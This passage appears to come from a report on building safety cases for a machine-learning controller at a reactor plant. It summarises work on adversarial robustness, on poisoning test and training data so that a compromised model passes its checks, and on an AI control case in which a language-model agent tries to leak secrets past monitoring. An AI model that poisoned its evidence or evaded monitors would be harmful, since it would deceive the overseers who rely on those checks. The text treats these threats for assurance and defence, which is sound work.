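A safety case should not count a model's accuracy on ordinary data as evidence that the model can withstand attack, because an attacker can seek out the few faults it misses. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) advises engineers to verify a model on data that its developers have not seen, which supports a claim about faults that occur by chance. For claims about attackers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to state exactly what an attacker can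 know and change, and to test a defence with attacks designed to defeat it.

Attackers may also target the evidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues want safety cases to consider tools that deliberately fail to report what they find. Similarly, an attacker could alter a model's test data along with its training data so that the poisoned model passes. Keeping copies of the data that nobody on the plant network can change would guard against this.

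In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) assume the worst case, in which a language-model agent inside an AI company is trying to leak secrets, and argue that the company's monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Their evidence is a test in which a team playing the attacker builds a model that does its best to leak. The argument depends on that team being skilled enough, on the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the test, and on cautious estimates of the remaining risk.

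A version for the reactor would assume that the attacker has complete control of the model. Suppose the attacker finds a way to make the reactor overheat despite the limits, and staff stop using the model after the first trip. A runaway then happens only if the trip is out of action at that moment, which has a probability of 0.005. Accidents already account for 0.0005 runaways a year out of the 0.001 that the owner tolerates, so the limit allows

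0.0005 / 0.005 = 0.1 compromises a year, or one in 10 years.

If an attacker who takes over the model has a 10% chance of also being able to disable the trip, the probability of a runaway after a compromise rises to about 0.1, and the limit allows only about one compromise every 200 years. Showing that an attacker cannot reach the trip therefore makes the safety case depend much less on guesses about how often attacks succeed. It is also the most practical reply to the objection that attacks have no stable probability.

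A safety case should include tests by a hostile team and state their limits. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that measures how much effort its testers need to get past its safeguards, and uses that to estimate how many real attackers would give up. For the reactor, two weeks of failed attacks by three specialists would support only the claim that the model resists three specialists for two weeks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed with their attacks on published defences that better attackers exist. The test result also becomes less reliable as AI tools reduce the effort an attack takes.

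Finally, the case should state what would reopen it. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose tying claims to measurements that show when a claim may no longer hold. For the reactor's model, the triggers might be:

- The plant retrains the model or replaces a sensor that it reads.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on similar models.
- Staff change the limits on the set point, or connect the model or the trip to another network.
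- The limiter rejects noticeably more of the model's set points than it did during testing.

The last one could reveal an attack or only a change in the cooling water, and staff have to investigate in either case.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, argue that a safety case for AI has to cover the whole system and its setting, whatever the model's capability. In a plant, that means covering the model, the operator, the fallback controller and the trip.

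### Openness and secrecy

Safety engineers share their reasoning so that others can find mistakes in it, but security staff may prefer to keep it hidden. Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument gives an attacker a blueprint of the system's weaknesses. A safety case on the file server that the intruders searched at Petro Rabigh would have been useful to them, particularly if it listed unpatched flaws and the reasons for tolerating them.

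Keeping the case secret means fewer people can notice that the third claim about the reactor is missing. Under the UK Institution of Engineering and Technology's code of practice, as summarised in Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, organisations should promote an open, learning culture "whilst maintaining appropriate confidentiality", but they decide for themselves what is appropriate.

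A plant can share part of its safety case and withhold the rest. Workers, regulators and neighbours could see the claims, the accident rate the owner tolerates and an outline of the argument. Only the plant and an independent assessor would see firewall rules, software versions and details of unpatched flaws. Companies that seek approval for new nuclear reactor designs in Britain already publish safety reports with sensitive information removed. This approach depends on the assessor reading the withheld part, and the Nimrod review criticised the aircraft's independent adviser for approving work it had not properly checked.

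Some claims in a safety case may be true only while the case stays secret. Engineers should record that secrecy as an assumption, and they have good reason to doubt it, since the intruders at Petro Rabigh were inside the company's network for months.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to compare the three approaches. The published examples are outlines or deal with medical devices, pairs of standards or imaginary AI companies. None is a joint case for a working industrial plant that uses machine learning. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses*, a British government advisory from November 2025, said there were not yet any worked examples of combining safety and human factors work with the government's approach to building in security from the start. A plant's operators would have to try both methods on their own equipment to learn whether two linked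 cases find more conflicts than one.
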